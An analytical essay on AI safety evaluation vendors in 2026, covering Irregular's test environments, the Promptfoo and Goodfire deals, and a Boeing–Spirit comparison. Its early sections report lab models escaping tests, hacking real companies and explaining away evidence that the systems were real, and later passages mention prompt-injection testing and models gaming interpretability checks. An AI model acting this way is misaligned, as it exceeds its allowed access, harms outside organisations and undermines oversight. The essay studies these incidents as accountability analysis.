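On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face. Irregular was not involved, but the news prompted Anthropic to search its own tests for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the search began on 23 July, and that Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day. By the next day it had found three incidents, all involving Irregular's test environments.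 Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July, and two days later Irregular told OpenAI about an incident involving OpenAI's models.

| Incidents | Made public | Irregular's test environment? | How the models reached the internet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 21 July | No | They exploited a previously unknown flaw |
| Anthropic's models, four incidents | 30 July (three) and September (one) | Yes | A misconfiguration left it open |
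| OpenAI's models, one incident | 4 August | Yes | A misconfiguration left it open |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in UK government tests | 4 August | No | The testers deliberately gave them access |
| Meta's model, one incident | By 6 August | Yes | Irregular says it was the same issue |
| Google's model, three incidents | 18 September | Yes | Irregular says it was the same issue |

The UK tests belonged to the AI Security Institute. It found 19 events in which models went beyond the scope of its tests, two of which involved an OpenAI model.

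Anthropic discovered its fourth incident, which dated from January, only because it was assembling transcripts for METR to review. Its July search had missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. METR therefore helped uncover a serious incident before its investigation had started. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, a post from August, traces the labs' disclosures to a single test scenario, which asked whether a model could help a malicious employee get at a company's data. The fictional company's name turned out to match a real domain. This doesn't fit Anthropic's account, in which the three incidents it disclosed in July came from three different scenarios and only one involved a matching name. The difference matters because an open connection in several tests suggests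 a weakness in how Irregular set up its environments, not just a badly chosen name in one test.

Irregular was also slow to tell the public how many labs the problem had affected. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 7 August the company declined to say whether it had affected any clients beyond Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Irregular later told Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, that it had notified all the relevant labs in late July, so it presumably knew about Google when it declined to answer. In its August post, Irregular wrote that it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers", but elsewhere in the post it wrote "some of the relevant parties". Only the second was true, since Google said nothing publicly until 18 September.

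Irregular's contracts may have required this silence. Either way, each lab decided when the public heard about its own model. Constantin (2026) points out in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that people spent weeks reading about what looked like separate breakouts at different companies, when much of the problem lay with one supplier.

### Who left the connection open

In Anthropic's case, Irregular's environment had a live internet connection, but Anthropic's prompt told Claude that there wasn't one. Anthropic put this down to a "misunderstanding" between the two companies.

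It is hard to say whose misunderstanding it was. OpenAI says its tests with Irregular should have been isolated from the internet, which would make the open connection Irregular's error. But Sabin's source described the evaluations as typically internet-enabled and said that the labs and Irregular weren't fully aligned on procedures and safeguards. If so, the labs may have given their models false information about a connection that Irregular thought they knew about. A written specification for each test would show who was mistaken, but none is public. There may not have been a clear one, since Irregular now plans a better process for agreeing on each test's set-up with customers.

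The companies divided the blame in different ways:

- Anthropic said that either side could have prevented the incidents by checking the connection beforehand or monitoring the tests as they ran. It would make its fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone".
- OpenAI attributed its incident to a misconfigured testing environment, but also announced a review of its own approach to outside testing.
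- Google's security engineering chief, Heather Adkins, said Google had worked with its partner on changes to the partner's testing processes. Her published remarks don't mention any change to Google's own.
- Irregular admitted "human oversight" in choosing the company name and said it had left internet access open unintentionally. According to Globes' *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation* (2026), it accepted only part of the responsibility and also pointed to a set-up in its customers' software.

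Anthropic's division of responsibility seems about right. Irregular ran the environment, so it was in the best position to notice an open connection. But the labs were sending unreleased models, with their usual cybersecurity safeguards reduced, into another company's systems, so they had good reason to check what those models could reach. Anthropic found the problem within a day of looking for it. Anthropic concedes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its big security push that spring had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

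### Who answered for the models' behaviour

An open connection doesn't force a model to attack anyone, so the models' own behaviour is a separate question. According to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), Google doesn't consider Gemini's behaviour misaligned and says the model stopped when it determined that the systems belonged to real companies. Irregular says the incident reveals nothing particularly notable about any specific model, because the real site lacked common protections and most frontier models could easily exploit it.

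Anthropic at first took a similar view, saying in July that its incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. But in September, after a longer investigation, it concluded that its models had been misaligned. They had tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet and had been willing to cause harm to finish a narrow task.

The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5. When Anthropic reran parts of the incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model still took harmful actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated test with similar features, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80 per cent of the time, against about 30 per cent for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

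Anthropic's September view is better supported than its July one, which relied heavily on what the models had written about their beliefs, and it is more awkward for a lab to publish. Irregular had an obvious reason to blame the models, since that would have drawn some attention away from its environment, but its account was more flattering to its customers. The difference may simply reflect scope, since Irregular's post dealt mainly with the incident involving the matching name. Anthropic's model in that incident was Opus 4.7, whose behaviour Anthropic also found less worrying than Mythos 5's. Still, an evaluator's job is to tell people when a model has behaved dangerously, and here Anthropic judged its models more harshly than Irregular did.

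Neither account settles what anyone owes the organisations whose systems the models entered. Those organisations weren't parties to the testing contracts, and the first two that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed the intrusions. Martin asked Irregular, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic whether any of the affected organisations were considering legal action, and none of the four answered.

### What changed afterwards

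Irregular disabled the affected test and reviewed its logs. It says it is expanding its manual review of what models do during tests and setting up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about security and containment. It also promised a white paper on running such tests safely, and OpenAI said it would contribute to the paper.

Anthropic paused external cybersecurity testing of its unreleased models, then resumed it under new conditions. By default, tests must run without internet access, and the tester should verify this before each evaluation. Prompts must state what the model may and may not do, and a monitor should end any run that breaks these limits. Testers should also confirm that the exercise is solvable, because an agent that can't reach its intended target often looks for another.

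In August, Anthropic said it had asked every organisation testing its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to commit to these practices. By September it was calling them requirements. This is the clearest change to the terms on which Irregular works, although the companies haven't said publicly whether its contract or fees have changed.

Anthropic also signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents, some weeks before announcing METR's wider embedded role. METR initially got eight weeks, with access to transcripts and to employees permitted to share confidential information.

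OpenAI said its planned review would cover when to allow internet access, how to isolate and monitor tests, when to stop them, and who must tell whom about an incident. It said in the same statement that it would continue its partnership with Irregular.

Nevo told Globes that Irregular had lost no clients and that its relationships with them had grown stronger. He said this before Google's disclosure, and a founder has an incentive to say so, but OpenAI's statement supports him. In late September, Globes reported that Irregular was raising money at a valuation of $1.5 billion, more than three times its reported valuation a year earlier. The deal was not yet final, but the valuation is some evidence that investors didn't expect the labs to leave.

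### One supplier for several labs

A market with few buyers tends to have few sellers, because a specialist vendor has large fixed costs. Suppose it costs 6 a year to build and maintain a good set of simulated company networks, and each of four labs will pay 2 a year to use them. One vendor serving all four labs earns 8 and makes a profit of 2. If two vendors served two labs each, each vendor would earn 4 and lose 2. Twelve such labs could support up to four vendors.

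Real labs have somewhat more options than this, since they run their own tests and Anthropic uses several outside partners. But the alternatives weren't obviously safer in 2026. The AI Security Institute had its own incident in July, and Anthropic found misconfigurations in its internal test environments, though none led to a compromise outside.

When labs share a vendor, serious faults are less frequent, but each one affects every lab. Suppose any vendor has a 10 per cent chance of a serious fault in a given year, and that a fault affects all its customers. If four labs use four separate vendors, there is a 34 per cent chance that at least one lab has a problem, but only a 1 in 10,000 chance that all four do. If they share a vendor, both chances are 10 per cent. The average number of labs affected is 0.4 in either case.

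A shared vendor also runs so many tests that even rare failures will occur. Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. But it typically runs thousands of simulations before a model's release, often on several models, and it works for several labs. At a rate of 1 in 20,000, a vendor that ran 100,000 simulations would expect five incidents.

Anthropic's earliest known incident was in January, but neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed the open connection until July. Four customers should be more likely than one to spot a vendor's mistake, but each lab may have assumed that the vendor was checking or that another customer would have complained.

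Once Anthropic noticed its incident, sharing a vendor helped a great deal. OpenAI learned of its own incident two days after Anthropic contacted Irregular. With a separate vendor, OpenAI would have avoided this fault but might have taken much longer to find a similar one.

Better practice can spread in the same way. If Irregular builds Anthropic's conditions into its standard environment, the other labs will get safer tests without negotiating with a competitor. This isn't guaranteed, because Irregular argues that some tests need internet access to be realistic, and another lab could ask for looser settings. Anthropic also allows exceptions, but only if it and the tester can work out how to detect and halt a model that strays.

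### Influence or only blame

Having few close competitors protected Irregular's business. It apparently lost none of these customers, while a vendor with several close competitors might well have lost at least one.

There is much less evidence that its position gave it influence. The incidents led labs to change their procedures, and those changes might not have happened without Irregular, but it is a stretch to call that influence when the cause was Irregular's own mistake. Anthropic wrote the new conditions, and Irregular had to accept them to keep testing Anthropic's unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards. Irregular passed on better practices, but most of them seem to have come from a customer.

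The white paper would be a fairer test of Irregular's influence. If OpenAI or Google adopted a rule from it that they hadn't already planned and Anthropic hadn't already published, Irregular could reasonably claim to have changed how labs run dangerous tests.

Irregular could also use its position to ask for more time. It says it usually has about 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation, which is little time to check an environment carefully or to read transcripts in which problems start hundreds of steps in. A longer minimum would require labs to allow a few more days before a release, and they would find it hard to refuse a vendor they can't easily replace. But Irregular has not publicly asked for one. It says its new protocols will work within "the constraints of the testing process", so it seems to plan to fit the extra checks into the same few days.

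## Promptfoo and Goodfire: one vendor sold, one stayed independent

Irregular could pass better practices from one lab to another partly because no lab owned it. A lab can end this sharing by buying the vendor. In 2026 OpenAI bought Promptfoo, which makes software for testing AI applications, and explored buying Goodfire, an interpretability company, for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly refused, but then went to work inside OpenAI.

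The sale of Promptfoo has done little visible harm so far, mainly because anyone can copy its core software and run it without showing OpenAI anything. A sale of Goodfire would probably have harmed the other labs more, because they would have had to open up their models to a competitor's subsidiary. Goodfire refused to sell, but that has not made it an independent evaluator of OpenAI.

### What OpenAI bought

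Developers run Promptfoo on their own AI applications. *Promptfoo*, a page on a personal website, explains that the developer writes prompts and conditions that the answers should meet, and the program compares the results across models. It can also attack the application, for example with jailbreaks or prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that the AI reads. The same page reports that teams at OpenAI and Anthropic were using Promptfoo before the sale.

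Ian Webster and Michael D'Angelo founded Promptfoo in 2024. By March 2026 it had only 23 staff, but more than 350,000 developers had used its software and 130,000 used it each month, according to the founders' post *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*. Teams at more than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies relied on it. Published estimates of the company's value differ, though both come from the data company PitchBook. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI to Acquire AI Security Startup Promptfoo* gives $86 million after a July 2025 funding round, while CRN's *OpenAI Bets On AI Agent Security With Promptfoo Acquisition* gives about $119 million.

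Promptfoo had an unusually broad market but still sold itself to a lab after about two years, which is evidence against the idea that customers outside the labs keep a vendor independent. Income from those customers makes it easier for a vendor to refuse a bad offer, but it also makes the vendor more attractive to buyers. The founders' stated reasons for selling included more resources and access to research on the models themselves, which a lab can offer and ordinary customers can't.

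OpenAI (2026) announced on 9 March that it was buying Promptfoo. It planned to build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for companies that create and manage AI agents, so that the platform would include automated attacks and security tests. Customers would also get testing records to show auditors and regulators. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026) reports that the companies didn't disclose the terms. A week later, Promptfoo's public code repository carried a notice that the company had joined OpenAI.

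OpenAI and the founders both promised to keep developing the open-source version, and the founders added that it would support "a diverse range of providers and models". Eight months later, they seem to have kept that promise. In *Promptfoo*, a product profile updated in November 2026, Cankurt lists support for Anthropic's and Google's models as well as OpenAI's, and notes that a recent release added another outside provider. Sacra, an investment research firm, also lists Mistral, Cohere and IBM, among others.

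But keeping a rival on the list is only a minimum. OpenAI could still update the attacks on its own models first or give Frontier customers better tests than everyone else, and a developer comparing two models might not notice. There is no public evidence that it has done either.

The licence protects users more than the promise does. Promptfoo's core has an MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and sell the code. If OpenAI neglected the free version, another company could continue developing it from the last good copy. Sacra adds that the core tests run entirely on the user's own computer, so a developer at Anthropic could use them without sending the results to OpenAI. But the licence doesn't cover the paid features for large companies, and a company that copied the code wouldn't get the people who know how to maintain it.

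Sacra's *Promptfoo Trust Risk Post Acquisition* argues that companies using several labs' models may now see Promptfoo as biased and prefer neutral suppliers, such as Protect AI, SPLX or Noma Security. Sacra gives no count of customers who have left. Two of those three suppliers had also been sold by then, Protect AI to Palo Alto Networks and SPLX to Zscaler. Both buyers are security companies, so "neutral" here means having no ties to a model developer, even if the supplier has a parent company.

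The supply of independent vendors doesn't seem to be running out. Axios (2026) reported in February that Braintrust, which also makes tools for evaluating AI, had raised $80 million at a valuation of $800 million, several times either estimate of Promptfoo's valuation.

OpenAI has adopted Promptfoo's tool, which is the easiest grade of influence to reach. But Promptfoo tests the applications that customers build, and OpenAI's announcement is almost entirely about those customers. There is no public evidence that the purchase changed a safeguard on OpenAI's own models or affected a release.

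### What Goodfire sells

Promptfoo sends a model prompts and checks the answers. Goodfire's tools examine the model's internal activity, so they could in principle reveal a problem that doesn't show up in the model's answers to any test prompt.

Work on an open model suggests how this might help. Ai2, a nonprofit that publishes its Olmo models along with their training data, describes a method for predicting what a model will learn from its "preference" data, pairs of responses with one marked as better. Besides a rise in harmful answers, which researchers would have tested for anyway, the method revealed that the training made Olmo more willing to write stories about "fart fishing", which nobody would have thought to check. The researchers could trace such changes to particular examples because Ai2 had published the responses. At a closed lab, Goodfire would need permission to see such data.

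Goodfire has customers outside the labs. *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* announced the company's $150 million funding round at a $1.25 billion valuation in February 2026 and named Microsoft, the Mayo Clinic and the Arc Institute, a biology research centre, as partners. By then, Goodfire had also found a new class of biological markers for Alzheimer's disease by studying what another company's medical model had learned. Hospitals and biologists may be a better source of income for Goodfire than safety work, but they can't give it access to a frontier model.

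Anthropic has owned part of Goodfire since 2025. Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* lists Anthropic among the investors in a round led by Menlo Ventures, and quotes Amodei calling this kind of interpretability "among the best bets" for making AI systems understandable. Goodfire does not name Anthropic as an investor in its 2026 round, but its list ends with "and others". The size of Anthropic's stake is not public.

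### Why OpenAI wanted Goodfire, and why Goodfire refused

OpenAI's interest in Goodfire grew out of the break-ins of summer 2026. Altman and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times while OpenAI staff were trying to understand how the company's AI had caused the break-ins, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* adds that they discussed a possible purchase or partnership, and that Altman was particularly interested in Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher at Goodfire.

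Cammarata's work is controversial. In a 26,000-word blog post that drew wide attention in October, he argued that neural networks may be much easier to understand than researchers had assumed. In an old image-recognition model, for example, one neuron responded to both cars and cats. Cammarata found that it responded to a V shape common to both, although such neurons had seemed impossible to interpret.

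Newsroom America (2026) reports that one researcher called the post the most important AI paper of the year. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of a top model's workings.

If the sceptics are right, OpenAI considered paying $5 billion for tools that would explain very little about its models. It may still have thought the staff were worth the money, and Altman's interest in one researcher makes the proposed deal look partly like a way to hire people.

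Mowshowitz relays a report that Goodfire turned down OpenAI's offer because it thought it could be more valuable if it stayed independent. This second-hand account is ambiguous. Goodfire may have meant that it could do more good by working with everyone, or that its shares would soon be worth more than OpenAI was offering. Either way, Goodfire's shareholders gave up a large and certain gain, since the offer was at least four times the company's February valuation.

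Goodfire could afford to stay independent because it had raised $200 million in those two rounds and had partners outside AI labs. Longterm Wiki's *Goodfire* describes it as a public benefit corporation, like Apollo Research. That status lets directors weigh the company's mission against a high offer, but doesn't oblige them to refuse one.

### Whether Goodfire is independent of OpenAI

Goodfire is independent in the sense that OpenAI doesn't own it. It can end the arrangement, sell the same tools to Google DeepMind and choose what to research next. These freedoms matter to other labs, but the public learns little about OpenAI from them.

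Outsiders could rely on Goodfire's view of OpenAI's models only if Goodfire had some freedom to choose what it investigates and a right to publish what it finds. The known terms don't establish either. OpenAI says its four embedded assessors will "independently evaluate" its models and safeguards, but Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Among the other assessors, Transluce promises independent insights "to the company and to the public", and Apollo Research treats its right to explain the limits of its work as essential. Goodfire will publish some findings as the work goes on, but there is no public sign that it has comparable rights.

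When the pilot began, Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed, wrote that embedded auditing works only if auditors get an employee's access "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job", NPR reports. Goodfire's role is much closer to being hired for a specific job, so it shouldn't count as a fourth outside check on OpenAI.

Contract work may even give Goodfire more influence than an evaluator has. Goodfire can point out a problem during training to the people who can fix it, and they don't have to worry about how the finding will look in public. If OpenAI later published an account of a training run it changed because of a Goodfire finding, that would be better evidence of a changed safeguard than anything known about Promptfoo.

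This kind of influence would make Goodfire a poor judge of the finished model, because it would partly be assessing its own work, as Irregular might be. Longterm Wiki describes a further debate about Goodfire's move into "intentional design", which uses interpretability to guide training. In one experiment, Goodfire used this approach to halve the rate at which a language model made things up. The worry is that a model trained against an interpretability tool may learn to pass the tool's checks without becoming honest. METR raised the same problem about penalising what a model writes in its reasoning. A lab could reduce this risk by reserving some of its tools only for testing.

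Anthropic's investment in Goodfire also creates a possible conflict of interest, because Goodfire is studying OpenAI's models while they are being trained. Under Anthropic's standard for evaluators, they should not own shares in the lab they assess, but here a competitor of the lab may own part of the evaluator. Anthropic might welcome harsh findings about OpenAI or want to learn how OpenAI trains its models. There is no sign of either problem, and OpenAI evidently thought the risk acceptable. If OpenAI had bought Goodfire, Anthropic would have received part of the price, assuming it still held its shares.

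### Neutrality and what it is worth

Earlier deals suggest that customers care less about whether a vendor has an owner than about whether the owner competes with them.

| Vendor | Deal | What it meant for the buyer's competitors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robust Intelligence, AI security | Cisco announced its purchase in August 2024 | Cisco sells protection for many developers' models |
| Protect AI, AI security | Palo Alto Networks announced its purchase in April 2025, reportedly for about $650 million | Palo Alto Networks also sells across models |
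| CalypsoAI, AI security | F5 announced its purchase in September 2025, for $180 million | F5 also sells across models |
| Lakera, AI security | Check Point announced its purchase in September 2025, reportedly for about $300 million | Check Point also sells across models |
| Wiz, cloud security | Google agreed in March 2025 to pay $32 billion | Google promised that Wiz would keep serving rival clouds |
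| Scale AI, training data | Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49 per cent in June 2025 and hired the chief executive | Google and OpenAI moved their work elsewhere |
| Humanloop, AI evaluation tools | Anthropic hired the founders and much of the team in August 2025 | The service closed to everyone |
| Promptfoo, AI testing | OpenAI announced its purchase in March 2026 | The free version still supports rival models |

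The first four buyers are security companies that don't build frontier models. They earn more if their products work with every lab's models, so they have no obvious reason to favour one lab. A vendor with such an owner can still publish unflattering comparisons of the labs' models. In January 2025, researchers at Robust Intelligence, which Cisco had bought, tried 50 harmful prompts on R1, a model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek. They reported that all 50 worked, compared with 26 per cent on OpenAI's o1-preview and 86 per cent on its GPT-4o. METR, which has no owner but needs the labs' cooperation, tried not to invite comparisons between companies. The Cisco team could be blunter because it was testing models that anyone could use.

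Scale AI shows how quickly a vendor can lose customers when its owner competes with them. Scale supplied labs with labelled training data, so its staff knew much about what each lab was working on. Reuters reported within days of the Meta deal that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to leave, although it had expected to pay Scale about $200 million that year. OpenAI also wound down its work with Scale, but it had reportedly begun doing so months earlier, so the Meta deal can't fully explain that loss.

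Customers left Scale after Meta invested, even though Meta's nonvoting shares gave it no formal control. But Anthropic's investment in Goodfire didn't stop OpenAI from giving Goodfire access to its training runs. The size of the stake probably explains part of the difference. Scale's chief executive also moved to Meta to run its AI work, taking what he knew about Scale's customers with him.

Windsurf, which made a popular AI coding tool, lost some of its neutrality without being sold. In June 2025, when people expected OpenAI to buy it, Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explained that it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. The following month, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's exclusive right to complete its $3 billion deal had expired and that Google DeepMind was hiring Windsurf's founders.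 Google also paid $2.4 billion to license Windsurf's technology, according to *Powers Realign in AI-Assisted Coding*.

This is more worrying for a safety vendor than the Scale case. Windsurf's customers could still use Claude in other ways, but a vendor that tests unreleased models has nothing to test if a lab denies it access. Even a credible rumour that OpenAI was about to buy an evaluator might lead Anthropic to stop sharing unreleased models with that evaluator.

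Google's promise about Wiz is easier to believe than OpenAI's about Promptfoo. Wiz works across clouds, and many of its customers use Amazon's or Microsoft's. If Google dropped support for those clouds, it would destroy much of what it paid $32 billion for. OpenAI bought Promptfoo to make Frontier more attractive, so it would lose comparatively little by dropping support for Anthropic's models. The MIT licence partly makes up for this, because the free tool can survive without OpenAI's support.

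Customers can lose a product even if the buyer doesn't mean to hurt them. Anthropic said it had not bought Humanloop's software or other intellectual property, so it apparently wanted only the people, but Humanloop's customers still had to find another supplier. In December 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy Neptune, whose software tracked the progress of training runs, and Neptune closed its service to outside customers within months. OpenAI has kept Promptfoo available, though the open-source version was probably harder to close.

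### What research on acquisitions found

In *Killer Acquisitions*, Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma (2021) studied whether companies buy rivals to end their projects. They followed more than 16,000 drug projects from over 4,000 companies and looked at what happened when one drug company bought another. Some buyers already had a drug that treated the same illness in the same way as the one they acquired. If a buyer only wanted to develop new drugs, this overlap should not have made it more likely to abandon the acquired project.

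Acquired projects that overlapped with the buyer's products were about 23 per cent less likely to continue than those that did not. The effect was greater when the buyer faced little competition or its patent had many years left, which is what we would expect if buyers were protecting their profits. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that between 5.3 and 7.4 per cent of the acquisitions in their sample were "killer" deals. These were especially common just below the size at which companies had to notify the US competition authorities.

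The percentages don't apply to AI safety. A competing drug takes years to develop and a patent can block it, whereas a competitor can write another testing tool in months. Labs also have less motive to discontinue a tool that makes their products safer, and Promptfoo was still getting updates eight months after OpenAI announced the deal.

The overlap is growing, though. In *For Startups Facing the AI Safety Uproar, Cybersecurity Looms Larger*, Dotan, Weber and colleagues (2026) expect cyber-defence to become a major line of business for OpenAI and Anthropic. They quote the co-founder of Modal, an AI infrastructure company, who has partly replaced expensive security consultants with the labs' models. In October, The Information's *OpenAI Eyes Acquisition That Could Boost Cybersecurity Business* reported that OpenAI was in early talks to buy Trail of Bits, which finds and fixes flaws in open-source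 software. A lab that sells its own security testing has more reason to let a free competing tool decline.

A lab might want to silence an evaluator even if the two sell nothing similar, because a bad finding can hurt sales of the lab's models. If it bought the evaluator, the lab could continue every project and keep all the staff, but have them report their findings to managers instead of the public.

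The finding about deal size may transfer better. In 2026, US companies generally had to notify the authorities before completing a deal worth more than about $134 million. Both estimates of Promptfoo's value were below that, although OpenAI may have paid more. Labs can also hire a team without buying the company, and it is less clear whether merger rules apply then. Regulators have begun taking an interest in such deals. Dotan and colleagues report that the US Justice Department was looking at Nvidia's acqui-hire of the chip company Groq.

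In *Predictable Exodus* (2018), J. Daniel Kim used US Census records that link workers to their employers to compare people who joined a company because it bought their high-tech startup with the company's ordinary hires. About 33 per cent of the acquired workers left within a year, compared with 12 per cent of the ordinary hires. Kim argues that this is because ordinary hires chose their new employer, while most acquired workers had no say. The people who seemed to prefer working at startups were the most likely to leave.

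If Promptfoo's 23 staff left at the rate of Kim's acquired workers, OpenAI would lose seven or eight in the first year, compared with about three at the rate of ordinary hires. This estimate is rough, because a team this small may have received generous payments for staying, and OpenAI in 2026 may be a better fit for people who like startups than the average large company is. The Humanloop staff chose to take jobs at Anthropic, so they may behave more like ordinary hires.

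The gap could also be larger at safety vendors than Kim found, because some people join them to check labs from the outside and can no longer do that once a lab buys the company. Kim found that acquired workers who left were more likely to start companies, some of which competed with the buyer. Some of the expertise lost to the market in an acquisition may therefore eventually return, but the founders of a new evaluator would still need to persuade labs to give them access.

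### A better-placed team in one lab, or a supplier for all of them

Being acquired by a lab can help a vendor's team. The team no longer has to negotiate over each dataset or wait for a contract, it may get far more computing power, and it has colleagues who can act on what it finds. Promptfoo's founders gave this sort of reason for selling, and it is a good one if the lab has unusually serious problems and the will to fix them.

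When a lab buys a safety vendor, the loss to everyone else depends on how much of the vendor's work they can still use. Suppose a vendor improves safety by 2 points at each of four labs, for a total of 8. One lab buys the vendor, and better access raises its improvement to 5. If the other three lose the vendor's work completely, the total falls to 5. If they can still use a free version that gives them 1.5 each, the total rises to 9.5. The purchase increases the total as long as the other three keep more than 1 point each.

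Promptfoo could plausibly pass this test because its free version is still available, although its team's work on Frontier may do little for the safety of OpenAI's own models. Goodfire would have had more trouble passing if OpenAI had bought it. An interpretability vendor needs access to the inside of a lab's model, which is about the most valuable thing the lab owns, and Anthropic would have been very unlikely to give that access to an OpenAI subsidiary. Goodfire could still have published its methods, as it has with some of its research, but rival labs would have lost access to the people who know how to apply them.

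OpenAI also got much of what it wanted without buying Goodfire, whose researchers are working on OpenAI's training runs. Other labs can still hire Goodfire. If this arrangement lasts, it weakens the argument that a vendor has to sell itself to have much effect inside a lab. But OpenAI can end the arrangement far more easily than it could undo a purchase, so Goodfire has less security than an internal team would.

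For an organisation that mainly sells findings, the loss would be close to total. If OpenAI bought Apollo Research, Apollo's reports on OpenAI would become internal testing, and its reports on Anthropic would come from a competitor. Outsiders would have little reason to trust either, however good the work was. The staff might still make OpenAI safer, but OpenAI could get a similar benefit by hiring a few of them instead of buying Apollo.

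### How the hope of a sale affects candour

Most startup investors expect to get their money back through a sale or a stock market listing. Promptfoo raised $18.4 million in July 2025 and agreed to a sale about eight months later. If a vendor's likely acquirers are labs, the possibility of a sale can affect what the vendor says about them long before one makes an offer.

In the simple model of when an evaluator reports bad news, an evaluator that gains 1 from speaking up will do so if its expected loss is only 0.5. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the lab will buy the company, and a sale would make the owners better off by 20. If public criticism would rule out the sale, the expected loss from speaking up rises by 2, to 2.5, and the evaluator stays silent. It would speak up only if it thought the chance of a sale was below 2.5 per cent. Having many clients does little to offset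 this incentive, because one sale can be worth more than all of them together.

A vendor that hopes to be bought still has reason to look for problems. OpenAI became interested in Goodfire just when it needed to understand what had gone wrong with its own systems, so a vendor that is good at finding serious faults may well attract a better offer. But it will do best by reporting those faults to the lab privately. This is a small problem for tools like Promptfoo, whose users run their own tests and see the results. It is a bigger one for a company like Irregular, whose main product is findings and whose investors will eventually want a return. There is no public evidence that any of these companies has softened a finding in the hope of a sale, though it would be hard to detect.

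A vendor has less reason to please the labs if it thinks a security company might also buy it. Cisco or Palo Alto Networks, for example, might pay more for a vendor known for exposing weaknesses in every lab's models, because that reputation would help sell security products.

A vendor that counts on being acquired can also end up with nothing. Palazzolo, in *OpenAI Acquired Patents from Altman-Backed AI Chip Startup Following Failed Acquisition*, reports that Rain AI, a chip company Altman had invested in, failed to find a buyer and lost almost all its employees. OpenAI considered buying the company but bought only some of its patents. An evaluator that had spent years trying not to offend a lab could end up in the same position, with little reputation for candour to fall back on.

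Nonprofits such as METR and Transluce have no shares to sell, so they don't face this temptation, although a lab can still offer their staff jobs. A for-profit evaluator could get some of the same protection by promising not to sell itself to any lab within, say, three years of assessing it. The cool-off periods in OpenAI's pilot are meant to deal with a similar conflict of interest. Investors would probably pay less for shares in a company that made this promise, but outsiders would have more reason to believe its reports.

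## Boeing and Spirit AeroSystems

Spirit AeroSystems is a better guide to what happens to a supplier that depends on one powerful customer for decades than the AI deals of 2025 and 2026, which are too recent. Boeing sold the business in 2005, stayed its main customer for twenty years, and bought it back in December 2025 after a panel blew out of a nearly new Boeing 737 in flight.

The evidence suggests that Boeing and Spirit both did poor work and that neither could easily stop doing business with the other. Boeing did press Spirit for lower prices, but the common account that this pressure caused the collapse in quality seems incomplete.

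### A supplier Boeing couldn't replace

Spirit began as Boeing's factories in Wichita and Tulsa, which Boeing sold to the investment firm Onex for about $900 million in cash. Meyer's *A Missed Opportunity?* quotes a Boeing statement that gave "lower procurement costs" as one benefit of the sale. Boeing evidently expected buying parts from Spirit to cost less than making them itself.

Spirit AeroSystems' *Form 10-K* (2007), an annual filing with the US financial regulator, shows how much Spirit and Boeing depended on each other. In 2006, Boeing provided 91 per cent of Spirit's revenue, and Airbus, Boeing's main competitor, provided another 8 per cent. Spirit was the sole supplier of 96 per cent, by value, of the products it sold to the two companies. For most of the parts Boeing bought from Spirit, the contracts barred Boeing from making them or buying them elsewhere, generally for as long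 as it built the aircraft.

The main contract fixed prices for existing parts only until May 2013. After that, Boeing and Spirit had to negotiate prices for parts that Boeing had to buy and Spirit had to make. Spirit used more than 20,000 major pieces of equipment, and replacing its buildings and equipment would have cost about $5.1 billion. Much of that equipment was probably worth little to anyone but Boeing, which exposed Spirit to hold-up, where a buyer uses a supplier's dependence to demand better terms. Boeing was exposed too, because a new supplier would have needed its own equipment, and new testing and certification could have delayed production.

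In the 2010s, Boeing used its bargaining power to seek price cuts from suppliers under a programme called Partnering for Success, and in 2017 it reached a new settlement on prices with Spirit. The companies don't publish what Boeing paid for each fuselage, so outsiders have to judge the effect from Spirit's accounts. Spirit was still profitable after the settlement, reporting operating income of $843 million in 2018 and $761 million in 2019.

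Spirit's big losses came after production collapsed. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, regulators grounded the model, and then the pandemic began. Boeing's output of 737s fell from about 52 a month to fewer than ten, while many of the costs of Spirit's fuselage factory stayed the same. Spirit's original contract had set higher prices at lower volumes, but any such protection fell well short of covering the losses. Spirit AeroSystems (2024) reported net losses of $546 million in 2022 and $633 million in 2023. The operating loss in 2023 was $151 million, and much of the rest of that year's net loss was interest on debt.

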